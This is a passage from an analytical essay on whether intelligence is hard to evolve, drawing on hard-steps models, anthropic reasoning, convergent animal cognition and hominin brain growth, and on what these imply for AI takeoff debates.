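Carter had already answered a version of the oxygen argument in 2007. He argued that living things put the oxygen into the air, so its late arrival may itself be the result of a hard step. Mills and colleagues reply that, once photosynthesis had evolved, a rise in oxygen may have been only a matter of time. They accept that if the rise was unlikely, it would itself be a hard step, though a geological one.

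Oxygen also leaves some of the delay unexplained. By their own figures, the air had enough oxygen for complex cells about 2.2 billion years ago, hundreds of millions of years before the oldest widely accepted fossils of such cells. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version of their model in which land vertebrates and then intelligence became possible only after oxygen rose. Fast rates became more likely, but the model still gave a probability of more than 60 percent that the chance of intelligence evolving was less than one in a trillion. That 60 percent figure depends on the same generous prior.

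Two later papers defend hard steps. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, argues that they give the simplest explanation of why we see no sign of intelligent aliens. This is modest support, because astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the sky in any depth. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, think that two steps, the genetic code and symbolic language, were hard for reasons unrelated to the environment. A genetic code is useless without molecules that can read it, but cells build those molecules from instructions written in the code, so each seems to need the other first. Prokopenko and colleagues make a similar case for language. They present their account as a conjecture and do not estimate how long either step should take.

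Telescopes could help settle the dispute. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich air should be common on older Earth-like planets. If the origin of life was a hard step, gases produced by life should be rare everywhere. If photosynthesis was the hard step, astronomers should find signs of simple life but very little oxygen. On Earth, geologists can test whether each innovation appeared soon after conditions allowed it. A long delay would suggest that the innovation was improbable, and several independent origins would suggest that it was not.

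### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers also disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows the set-up. One person then learns that her room is among the first ten, and must work out how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

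Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers in some reference class, such as everyone the coin toss created. Before she learns her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, she was certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, she had only a 1 percent chance. Learning that she is in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

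The self-indication assumption adds that people should take their own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people, and learning the room number then makes the two equally likely.

| Rule | Chance of heads before she learns her room | Chance of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
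| Self-sampling with self-indication | 1/101 | 1/2 |

For the evolution of intelligence, the two rules can give enormously different results. With self-sampling, and with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, both Hard and Non-hard Intelligence predict that every observer will find that intelligence evolved on their planet. Our existence therefore favours neither, and any evidence has to come from details such as dates. Self-indication favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of 10^1000, because Non-hard Intelligence implies that many times more planets have observers like us. Even if the biological evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, that evidence would make no practical difference.

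Self-indication rules out extremely low probabilities of intelligence evolving, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues agree that accepting it would undermine their conclusion. It does not imply that intelligence evolves quickly everywhere, because few civilisations would then find themselves on an old planet in an apparently empty galaxy.

Critics of self-indication reject it because of its other consequences. Anyone who accepts it and thinks there is even a small chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it does. Self-sampling's answers can depend on the choice of reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. Philosophers have not settled which rule is right, but under either one the bare fact that humans evolved adds little. Self-indication favours easy intelligence almost regardless of what biologists discover, while under self-sampling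 nothing follows from that fact alone.

### Hard for evolution, hard for engineers

If hard steps were real and intelligence is extremely rare in the universe, how much this matters for AI depends on which steps were hard, and Carter's model can't show that. If they were the origin of life and of complex cells, then most planets have no animals, but that is no obstacle to building AI. Engineers don't need to reinvent cells because, as Shulman notes, they already have computers. The rarity of intelligence would also matter less for estimates of the computation that evolution used, since anyone repeating the search could start after those steps and leave out the planets where they never happened.

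Hard steps in the design of minds would be more relevant. The timing evidence allows for about one such step in the human lineage, and Prokopenko and colleagues would say it was language. Even if they are right, AI did not have to repeat that step, because language models learn from text that people have written.

Evolution could also have been lucky much earlier, in a way we couldn't detect from the dates. Shulman and Bostrom consider the possibility that nervous systems evolve easily but that most kinds could never evolve into anything like a human brain. Whichever kind came first would occupy the niches and keep better ones out. Planets with an unsuitable kind would never produce observers, and on planets with a suitable kind, the timing of later steps would look normal. AI researchers could likewise put most of their effort into a design that eventually stops improving, but they can return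 to an abandoned idea or fund several designs at once.

Shulman also suggests that, because so few hard steps lie close to humans, there might be little warning between AI at the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee and AI at the human level. This goes beyond the model, which gives no way to convert evolutionary time into years of engineering. A step counts as easy if evolution could be expected to complete it within a planet's habitable lifetime, so even a step that typically takes a hundred million years is easy.

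The hard-steps argument also does not apply to capabilities beyond the human level. Hard steps leave a pattern in the record because no observer could exist without them, but no observer needed a superhuman mind to evolve first. The Earth will become too hot in roughly a billion years, but that is unrelated to how long a further advance would take. *Homo sapiens* has existed for only a few hundred thousand years, so we would not expect to see a more intelligent species yet, whether the next step is easy for evolution or practically impossible.

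## Intelligence that evolved more than once

Convergent evolution, when separate lineages independently evolve similar traits, is better evidence than our own existence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because nothing guaranteed that observers would also find intelligence in crows or octopuses. Suppose an ability has a one-in-a-million chance of evolving in any given lineage, each planet has a thousand suitable lineages, and observers can't exist without the ability. All observers will then find it in their own ancestry, but only about one in a thousand will find it in another lineage on their planet.

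### What other animals can do

Several lineages that split from ours long ago include animals that use tools and solve unfamiliar problems.

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | An example of what they do |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | About 6 million years ago | Match children aged two and a half on tests with physical objects |
| Capuchin monkeys | More than 36 million years ago | Pass on traditions of tool use |
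| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Break off branches to swat flies |
| Crows, ravens and parrots | About 300 to 320 million years ago | Make hooked tools from twigs (New Caledonian crows) |
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Carry shells around to use later as a shelter |

Two species with a distant common ancestor evolved an ability independently only if that ancestor lacked it. Humans and chimpanzees inherited much of their intelligence from the same apes, so chimpanzees serve mainly as a point of comparison here. For the other animals, *Children of time* (Mussini, 2023) collects fossil and anatomical evidence that high intelligence evolved after the common ancestor they share with us. A common measure is the encephalisation quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body size, so that an average mammal scores 1. An early relative of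 elephants scored about 0.2, a tenth of the figure for elephants today. The last common ancestor of whales and hippos scored about 0.5, and dolphins now score 4 to 5. The ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that may not have had a brain.

Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) made the most systematic comparison between birds and apes in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. They took a set of tests that psychologists had designed for apes and children and adapted it for eight hand-raised ravens. In one task, an experimenter hid a peanut in one of two cups and shook only the empty one. A raven that heard no rattle had to infer that the food was in the other cup. In another task, two strips of cloth each had food at the far end, but one strip was in two pieces, so pulling it didn't bring the food closer. Other tests covered counting, following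 a person's gaze, and keeping track of food while the experimenter moved the cups.

The ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans at handling quantities and reading a person's intentions, slightly worse at causal reasoning and communication, and clearly worse at tracking hidden food. They already performed at this level at four months old and did not improve over the following year.

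These results are less impressive because the tests may not distinguish between levels of intelligence. Macaques and baboons had done almost as well as the apes on the original version. Results also depend on how the experimenters treat the animals. In another study, four species of parrot performed no better than chance on every group of tasks, even though other parrots have learned to count and name objects. The people who tested the ravens had raised them by hand, unlike those who tested the parrots. Pika and colleagues do not claim that ravens and apes are equally intelligent in general or solve the tasks in the same way.

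Other evidence for bird intelligence does not depend on that set of tests. Shulman and Bostrom cite a crow named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. According to Mussini, Goffin's cockatoos make several different tools and use them in sequence, which biologists had previously seen only in primates.

The evidence for octopuses and elephants is more a collection of separate feats. Octopuses solve puzzles and find their way from memory, and their relatives the cuttlefish will pass up food now to get better food later. Elephants have excellent memories and some sense of number. But they are less able than chimpanzees to use tools or recognise themselves in a mirror, according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*.

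### How birds and mammals build their brains

Birds and mammals may have inherited the brain circuits behind their similar abilities from a common ancestor, or evolved them separately. In mammals, the neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers, handles much of perception and reasoning. In birds, the neurons sit in clusters instead. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found circuits in bird brains that closely resembled those of the neocortex, and concluded that both groups had inherited them. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the neocortex and the bird clusters grow from different regions, which suggested that they had evolved separately.

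In February 2025 the journal *Science* published studies that combined the two approaches. One of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, compared chicks, mice and geckos. All three have a circuit in which one group of neurons receives signals from the senses, a second combines them, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. The researchers injected chick embryos at different ages with a chemical that marks newly formed cells, to see when each group formed. They also measured which genes were active in individual cells.

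The finished circuits were alike but had developed differently. In the chick's main circuit, the neurons that receive sensory signals form first, whereas in the mouse other cortical neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse combine signals, while the last to form in that part of the chick's brain do not join the circuit. Geckos have one circuit that develops in the mammalian order and another that develops like the bird's.

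*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) presents an atlas of the cell types in the chicken's forebrain and compares it with atlases for mice and reptiles. Birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, with mammals and reptiles. Most types of excitatory neuron, which pass signals on, have diverged, except in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Excitatory neurons from two different parts of the bird embryo also became more alike as they matured. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also found that inhibitory neurons were conserved while excitatory ones had diverged. The two studies are not fully independent, because the neurobiologist Fernando García-Moreno helped to lead both.

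García-Moreno, quoted in the University of the Basque Country's *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* (2025), concludes that evolution has produced "multiple solutions for building complex brains". This seems right at the level of cells and embryos, but birds and mammals evolved much the same circuits. The similarity could be because few layouts work well, or because both groups started with the same materials. A third study, described in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, found that mice, chickens and humans share some of the DNA that controls how these regions develop.

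Octopuses are a better test of how many designs work, because their brains look nothing like those of vertebrates. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that there are few ways to build an intelligent vertebrate brain, but that outside vertebrates "it's a wild west". So at least two very different brain designs can solve puzzles, though both use neurons.

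The 2025 studies provide less evidence about reasoning itself, because they traced circuits that process sensory information, and geckos have these circuits too. The results show that birds and mammals separately evolved circuits that advanced cognition uses, but these are only part of what makes a raven clever.

### Whether more neurons mean more intelligence

Comparisons between species also suggest a way to predict what larger AI systems will do. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described a rough ranking from insects through small fish, lizards, rats, crows and primates to humans, with about ten times as much computation at each step. If the ranking is right, developers who increase computation tenfold should expect an improvement as noticeable as the difference between a rat and a crow.

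Neuron counts are a crude stand-in for computation, but they do rise along the ladder from honeybees to humans. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, a frog about 16 million, a pigeon 310 million, a chimpanzee 28 billion and a human 86 billion. Humans have only about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, yet humans build computers while chimpanzees use sticks as tools. Either the value of extra neurons changes greatly along the ladder, or much of the human advantage comes from something else.

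Elephants do not fit the pattern of intelligence rising with total neuron count. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total. However, 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Counting only cortical neurons puts humans ahead, with about 16 billion compared with the elephant's 5.6 billion.

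Whales once seemed to be an exception even to the cortical count, with more cortical neurons than humans but no greater intelligence. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) had made this argument themselves, but withdrew it in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* after *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* reported only 3.17 billion neurons in the cortex of a brain twice the weight of a human's. The new count comes from a single brain, but it suggests that the older estimates for whales were far too high.

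The cortical neuron count has a weakness too, because researchers already knew which species should come first. With several measures to choose from, such as brain weight, brain weight relative to body size, total neurons and cortical neurons, they could easily find one that ranks humans highest. A better test is whether the measure also ranks other animals correctly.

Onur Güntürkün, who studies bird brains at Ruhr University Bochum, points out that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same things as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain. Part of the explanation is that birds' neurons are packed more densely. *Bird brains* reports that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size. If primate brains are about equally dense at every size, the bird would still have only about a twentieth as many neurons as the chimpanzee.

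Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. Figures in *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* imply that songbirds have about one neuron there for each one in the cerebellum, whereas mammals have about one for every four. Allowing for this reduces the chimpanzee's lead to roughly eightfold, which is still nearly a full step on Christiano's ladder, even though the two animals score about the same on many tests. Smaller and more closely packed neurons may communicate faster, so a better design can make up for having fewer neurons.

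Larger animals also have more neurons, regardless of how they use them. Caspar and colleagues calculate that body mass explains about 80 percent of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals and about 90 percent among primates. They consider neuron counts a noisy guide to intelligence, especially when comparing distantly related animals, but do not dismiss them altogether. Birds with more neurons, for example, invent more new ways of feeding in the wild.

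The ladder therefore gives some support to the idea that more computation helps, but not to the idea that each tenfold increase brings a fixed gain. The animals on it also differ in their bodies, senses and lifespans. AI scaling laws are better evidence because they are based on networks of similar design.

### Whether human-level intelligence would evolve again

No second lineage has reached the human level. The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver thinks this is because human-like intelligence, which he defines as the ability to build a radio telescope, is a peculiarity of one species. His *Paleontological Tests* (2007) argues against the "Planet of the Apes Hypothesis", the idea that other animals would evolve to take our place if we disappeared.

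Supporters of the hypothesis pointed to the growth of brains in the fossil record. Lineweaver replies that anyone who picks a species' most extreme trait and traces it back through its ancestors will see a rising trend. Doing this for elephants, for example, would show a trend towards longer noses. Most lineages that split from ours kept roughly the same relative brain size, so there is no general pressure towards larger brains.

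This is a good argument against a universal trend. But several lineages did evolve much larger brains, and a trait can evolve repeatedly without becoming common. Lineweaver answers that these cases were not really independent. Birds, dolphins and humans inherited the same genes for building heads and brains, so it is unsurprising that those genes sometimes changed in the same direction. Mussini objects that this explanation works poorly for octopuses if our common ancestor with them had no brain.

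Lineweaver also points out that species on separate continents did not evolve to fill an "intelligence niche". His favourite example, according to BBVA OpenMind's *Why Do Big Islands Give Rise to Such Unique Creatures* (2022), is Australia, which was isolated for 55 to 100 million years and produced kangaroos and platypuses but nothing like a human.

A few continents are a very small sample. If each of three isolated continents had a 10 percent chance of producing human-level intelligence, there would be a 73 percent chance that none of them did. Australia's history is evidence against the idea that such intelligence is nearly inevitable within 100 million years, but not that it is fairly likely over a billion. Isolated places have also produced animals of well above average intelligence. Capuchins evolved their large brains in South America while it was cut off from other continents, New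 Caledonian crows live on a remote group of islands, and the kea, a New Zealand parrot, uses sticks to set off baited traps.

The disagreement is part of a larger one about chance in evolution. In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the history of life were rewound and run again, small accidents would change its course each time, and humans would almost certainly not appear. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, argued in 2003 that something like humans was close to inevitable, because separate lineages repeatedly evolve the same solutions. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, and both marsupials and placental mammals produced sabre-toothed predators.

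Both views fit Lenski's bacteria, where all 12 populations became fitter but only one evolved the ability to grow on citrate. Whether evolution repeats an outcome depends on how precisely we define that outcome. A second *Homo sapiens* is practically impossible, but another clever tool-user is quite likely. The likelihood of human-level intelligence evolving again is somewhere between the two, and we can't tell where from a single example.

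Mussini suggests that other intelligent animals may not have had enough time to develop technology like ours. Human technology depends on knowledge that accumulates over generations, which requires general intelligence, social life, tool use and learning from others. Mussini estimates that these preconditions appeared only within roughly the last 100 million years, and mostly much more recently. Dolphins' large brains are about 15 to 20 million years old, and the most sophisticated octopus brains evolved long after the octopus lineage began. Mussini concludes that humans are probably the first species on Earth to build a civilisation, but unlikely to be the last. However, parrots may have had most of the preconditions for 30 million years or more, so the final step does not seem to follow quickly once the others are in place.

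Humans may also have prevented a second case. Mills and colleagues suggest that, without human interference, two closely related species with human-like intelligence might be living on Earth today. But even without interference, we should not expect a second, unrelated species at our level. If such species arose at random about once every 100 million years, the chance of another appearing during the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed would be about 0.3 percent.

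The absence of earlier civilisations is harder to interpret. If the first intelligent species usually prevents others from evolving, whichever species came first would find itself alone. Intelligent dinosaurs, for example, might have prevented intelligent mammals from evolving. Shulman and Bostrom therefore warn that nobody can estimate how often human-level intelligence evolves just by counting the cases on Earth.

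### From animal minds to AI

Shulman sees three possible explanations for clever octopuses, crows and elephants:

1. Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once there are simple nervous systems.
2. Evolution easily reaches the level of a crow or a chimpanzee, but the step from there to a human is hard.
3. The common ancestor happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to improve, and every later lineage benefited from that luck.

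Convergence alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Under the second, a crow's brain might work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thought. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to chess programs, which beat every human at chess but use methods that don't carry over to most other problems. If so, building an AI system that matched a crow would not guarantee that we could build one that matched a person.

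The third explanation is that all the lineages inherited the same lucky trait. Eyes evolved in many groups of animals, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which the common ancestor already had. Similarly, some obscure feature of early nerve cells might have been both essential for intelligence and extremely improbable. Because the nervous systems that led to large brains share an ancient origin, comparisons between animals would never reveal how unlikely that feature was.

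Evidence from AI has made both concerns less important. Artificial neurons are far simpler than living ones, yet networks of them can now write software and prove theorems, so those abilities do not depend on a rare property of living cells. Any hard step between chimpanzees and humans did not stop AI developers either, although their models had the advantage of learning from human writing. Shared luck in Earth's geology or climate would make intelligent animals rarer without making AI any harder to build.

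The evidence from animals is strongest for basic cognition. Several lineages separately evolved memory, flexible learning and tool use, so these abilities do not need extraordinary luck once simple nervous systems exist. This supports the feasibility argument for a large part of the path from worm to human. We cannot infer how much computation or engineering each ability requires, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to produce them.

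The repeated evolution of intelligence provides almost no evidence about its ceiling. Humans went further than crows, elephants, dolphins and other apes, with a brain made of the same kinds of cells as a chimpanzee's. So even if those animals all stopped at a similar level because going further is very difficult, whatever held them back was not an absolute limit. To infer a ceiling above humans in the same way, biologists would need several lineages that had independently reached the human level and stopped there, but only ours has reached it.

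## The growth of the human brain

Hominins evolved greater intelligence than crows, elephants and the other apes, and their skulls preserve part of that history. A brain almost fills its skull, so researchers can estimate its size from the space inside. Optimists about AI point out that hominin brains grew for millions of years, which suggests that the benefits of extra intelligence kept outweighing the drawbacks, while sceptics point out that the growth stopped.

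### Seven million years of skulls

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) compiles the average volumes below. A chimpanzee's brain averages 405 millilitres (ml).

| Species | Approximate date | Average volume | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years ago | 360–370 ml | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago | 446 ml | 4 |
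| *Homo habilis* | 2 to 1.5 million years ago | 609 ml | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6 million years ago | 825 ml | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million to 110,000 years ago | 959 ml | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 200,000 years ago | 1,227 ml | 6 |
| *Homo naledi* | 300,000 years ago | 512 ml | 2 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000 to 40,000 years ago | 1,415 ml | 25 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000 to 50,000 years ago | 426 ml | 1 |
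| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | Before 12,000 years ago | 1,499 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, recent | Today | 1,330 ml | Over 500 |

Most of these averages rest on a few skulls, many of them broken. Estimates also vary with the method of measurement. Researchers measured one skullcap from Java at 870 ml using water displacement and at 959 ml using a scan. Researchers also disagree about which skulls belong to which species, and Tattersall and colleagues doubt that *H. naledi* and *H. floresiensis* belong in the genus *Homo*.

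Those two species are exceptions to the general growth in brain size. *H. naledi* lived around the time that *H. sapiens* was emerging, with a brain about a third as large. *H. floresiensis* stood about a metre tall but still made sophisticated tools, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Hominins also began making stone tools more than 2.6 million years ago without any clear increase in brain size, so brain volume is only a rough guide to what a hominin could do.

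Most of the growth happened in the last two million years or so. *Through Time and Across Traits* describes an analysis of 233 skulls by the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich. He found two pauses, each followed by a period of growth too consistent to be random. The first of these growth periods began 2.0 million years ago. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the brain volumes implies that brains doubled in size about every 1.7 million years. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* dates the upturn in brain size relative to body size a little earlier, to the appearance of *Homo* about 2.5 million years ago.

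Researchers disagree about whether brain size grew gradually within species or jumped when new species appeared. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tested this with 285 skulls. For each skull, they recorded the average date of its species and how much earlier or later than that average the individual lived. The species average should predict brain size if it jumped between species, while the individual's distance from that average should predict it if it grew within them. They accounted for body size and shared ancestry, and repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data with different family trees, ages and species labels.

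Only the second date had a significant effect. Later members of a species tended to have larger brains than earlier members, and the trend was steeper in recent species than in *Australopithecus*. For the 184 skulls with no body mass estimate, Püschel and colleagues usually drew a value at random from the range for the species. This could hide a link between body and brain size within species, in which case some of the growth in brains may reflect growth in bodies. Filling the gaps another way gave the same overall pattern.

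Tattersall and colleagues think that most increases in brain size came with new species. For example, they see no consistent growth among African skulls between 2 million and 900,000 years ago. In *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, Hubbe and Harvati (2026) question whether selection steadily favoured larger skulls. They measured 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls, and found that random change or fluctuation around a stable average usually fitted better than gradual selection in one direction. But they had only five or six time steps in each lineage, and their method favours simpler models when data are scarce. Chance alone probably did not enlarge the brain, because even in small hominin populations drift overwhelms only very small effects on fitness, and the extra food needed by a noticeably larger brain surely had a bigger effect.

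### Yudkowsky's argument from brain growth

Yudkowsky uses the growth of hominin brains to argue that the returns to thinking were not falling steeply. The argument treats the body as a budget:

1. A body can spend its energy on its brain, its immune system or anything else. Selection should shift energy between them until one more unit adds about as much fitness in one place as in another.
2. Suppose that a mutation improves the brain's algorithms, so that it can do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20.
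3. If more thinking would add little to fitness, or more neurons would add little to thinking, selection should shrink the brain and spend the saving elsewhere.
4. Hominin brains did acquire better algorithms. If enlarging an australopith's brain had been enough to make a human, the change would probably have taken much less time, because selection can alter the size of an organ quickly.
5. Brains grew anyway. More thinking must therefore have added substantially to fitness, and larger brains must have added substantially to thinking.

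Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, people may buy so much more light that they spend more on lighting in total.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the argument gives no figure for the returns. It is meant to counter the view that each equal step in intelligence needs several times as much hardware as the last. Getting from *Australopithecus* to *H. sapiens* did not take a brain a hundred times larger, even with five million years of better algorithms.

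A second part of the argument is about the pace of growth. Graphs of brain size over time look straight or curve slightly upwards, and Yudkowsky gets the same impression from tools and campfires. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) also found that brain growth relative to body size accelerated. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, growth should have slowed, and closely related species should have had time to catch up with the leader. Among the millions of poisonous species, for instance, none has poison so good that it has driven out the rest.

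The last step is to ask what happens when a mind improves itself. Let P be the total effort that has gone into improving a mind, and I its intelligence. Natural selection supplies effort at a rate that doesn't depend on I. A self-improving AI would supply effort at a rate that rises with I, and the simplest assumption is that the two are proportional. The result depends on how I rises with P:

| Intelligence as a function of total effort | Growth under steady selection | Growth when the mind supplies the effort |
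|---|---|---|
| I = P | Steady | Exponential |
| I = √P | Slowing | Steady |
| I = ln P | Slowing to a crawl | Still slowing to a crawl |

Yudkowsky thinks the fossils fit something like the first row, or better. A self-improving system would then either stall because it is too weak to make useful changes to itself, or improve faster and faster. In the third row, self-improvement hardly helps. The prediction of an intelligence explosion therefore depends on ruling out returns that diminish as steeply as in the logarithmic case. It also depends on thought being the main input. If each improvement requires waiting for a new chip factory or a long experiment, effort cannot rise in proportion to intelligence. Yudkowsky expects an AI to avoid most of that delay by improving its software and renting existing computers.

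### Other reasons for a brain to grow

The budget argument can rule out logarithmic returns only if nothing else changed while brains were growing. Suppose that a brain of size b brings a benefit of A·ln(e·b), where e is the efficiency of its algorithms and A is how much thinking is worth in the animal's environment. Suppose also that feeding the brain subtracts p·b from that benefit, where p is the amount subtracted per unit of brain. The best size is then A/p, which doesn't depend on e, so better algorithms don't change it. If returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically, better algorithms increase the best size, which is the case Yudkowsky has in mind.

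But with logarithmic returns, the best size also triples if p falls to a third, or if A triples. Probably p fell and A rose, both by a good deal. Cutting tools gave hominins a richer diet, and Hubbe and Harvati suggest that meat and cooking relaxed the energy limits on brain growth. Thinking could have become more valuable as hominins relied more on tools and on each other. We can't tell from the fossils how much of the growth came from a richer diet and how much from the shape of the returns.

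The graphs of brain size don't settle how intelligence scaled with brain volume either, because they show only volume and nobody has a scale for hominin intelligence. If intelligence rose at a constant rate while volume doubled every 1.7 million years, then intelligence grew with the logarithm of volume. Even with good measurements of both, a logarithmic relationship would be hard to distinguish from a linear one over a threefold range of volumes.

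Fitness returns also differ from cognitive returns. If females strongly prefer the cleverest male, or the best hunter in a group gets most of the meat, a tiny advantage in thinking can lead to many more offspring. Brains could then keep growing even though each addition improved thinking less than the one before. Yudkowsky accepts that sexual selection may have inflated the rewards for small cognitive gains, and that an AI working on a scientific problem gets no such bonus for being slightly better.

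Selection on brains may also have intensified. Once hominins competed mainly through cunning and cooperation, more of the variation in reproduction would have depended on the brain, so brains could have improved steadily even as further improvement became harder. Yudkowsky thinks selection probably did intensify, but replies that this leaves limited room for diminishing returns, because a mutation with a very small advantage usually disappears before it can spread. That sets a minimum for how much each successful mutation added to fitness, but not for how much it added to thinking, unless the two rose together.

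Several of our relatives nearly caught up with us. Tattersall and colleagues find that brains grew larger independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*, in eastern Asia, Europe and Africa. Neanderthals, who survived until about 40,000 years ago, had brains as large as those of *H. sapiens*. *H. sapiens*, whose dominance Yudkowsky takes as evidence against diminishing returns, has been the only species of *Homo* for just a small part of the fossil record, and may have eliminated its competitors itself.

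The human brain may have grown without direct selection for brain size. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, simulated females who divide their energy between the brain, the ovarian follicles that determine fertility, and the rest of the body. In the model, the brain learns skills that bring in more energy, and direct selection acts only on the number of follicles. Adult brain mass still evolved from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, because genes that put more energy into the brain also tended to produce more follicles later in life. With different settings, the model reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species, though the fit was poorer for *A. afarensis*.

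González-Forero concludes that brain growth could have been a by-product of selection for fertility. This need not undermine the budget argument, because the brain's skills in the model provide food for the body that produces the follicles. Human-sized brains evolved only when foraging was fairly difficult and the returns to learning diminished weakly, and brains stayed smaller when returns diminished strongly. The model therefore supports part of Yudkowsky's conclusion, at least for skills that bring in food. González-Forero suggests that culture may have kept the returns up by giving skilled individuals more to learn.

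The simulation is only one possible history. Its females reproduce without males and are equally likely to survive at every age, and the settings for each species were chosen to match its known size as closely as possible. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) defends the general approach by arguing that correlations cannot identify the cause. If large brains go with large social groups, for example, living in groups may have favoured larger brains, or larger brains may have made it possible to live in groups.

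Yudkowsky's claim that the human brain is "around four times" the size of a chimpanzee's is also slightly too high. By the averages above, the ratio is about 3.3, or 3.7 for people of the late Ice Age. A fourfold increase does fit the whole span from the earliest hominins to the late Ice Age. *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers* gives a range of 307 to 461 ml for individual chimpanzees. The correction makes little difference to the budget argument, which needs only the direction of change. It matters slightly more to people who expect a three- or fourfold increase in an AI system's computation to produce a leap like the one from ape to human. The wiring of human brains also changed over millions of years, so we can't infer from the size ratio how much computation such a leap would take.

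### Whether evolution changed its target

Paul Christiano offered a different explanation for the apparent leap in a 2018 blog post. *Changing selection pressures argument* takes its title from the name that the AI researcher Richard Ngo later gave to this explanation. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Selection on the ancestors of chimpanzees favoured survival and reproduction in the forest. Being slightly better at science or technology, or at passing on knowledge, did little for either.
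2. Chimpanzees are therefore much worse at these things than animals with brains of that size could be.
3. In the human lineage, selection began to favour such abilities. Many easy improvements were still available, so progress was fast.
4. AI developers select for useful abilities from the start. They should find the easy improvements as they go, and capabilities should rise more smoothly.

Christiano gives two reasons why selection would neglect culture. Selection can't favour an ability for the benefits it will bring to distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of sharing knowledge goes to the group. The explanation also fits the differences between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees see about as well as humans do and climb better, and selection favoured both abilities all along.

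If Christiano is right, the speed of human evolution is weak evidence about whether AI will leap from chimpanzee-level to human-level ability, because an AI with a chimpanzee's computing power, trained for reasoning, would already be far more useful than a chimpanzee. His argument is that progress will be smooth, but smooth progress can still be very fast. Christiano himself forecast much faster progress than mainstream forecasters did.

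Ngo examined the argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* by asking two questions, the first being whether simple changes to chimpanzees would have made them much better at accumulating culture. Ngo put the chance at about 50 percent. Perhaps culture is little use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human. For example, if each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the skill survives about 10 rounds of copying on average, but at 95 percent it survives about 20. A small improvement in copying could then make culture suddenly worthwhile, and the leap would be due more to how culture accumulates than to evolution having previously neglected to select for it.

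On the other question, Ngo gave only a 30 percent chance that AI developers will keep finding the simple, powerful changes to their systems. Researchers largely abandoned neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book in 1969, and they might overlook something equally important again. If they find it late, when computers are much more powerful, the jump in capabilities will be larger. Developers also can't always train for what they want. They may choose tasks that are easy to score and hope that other abilities follow, as they did with GPT-3, an early large language model trained to predict text.

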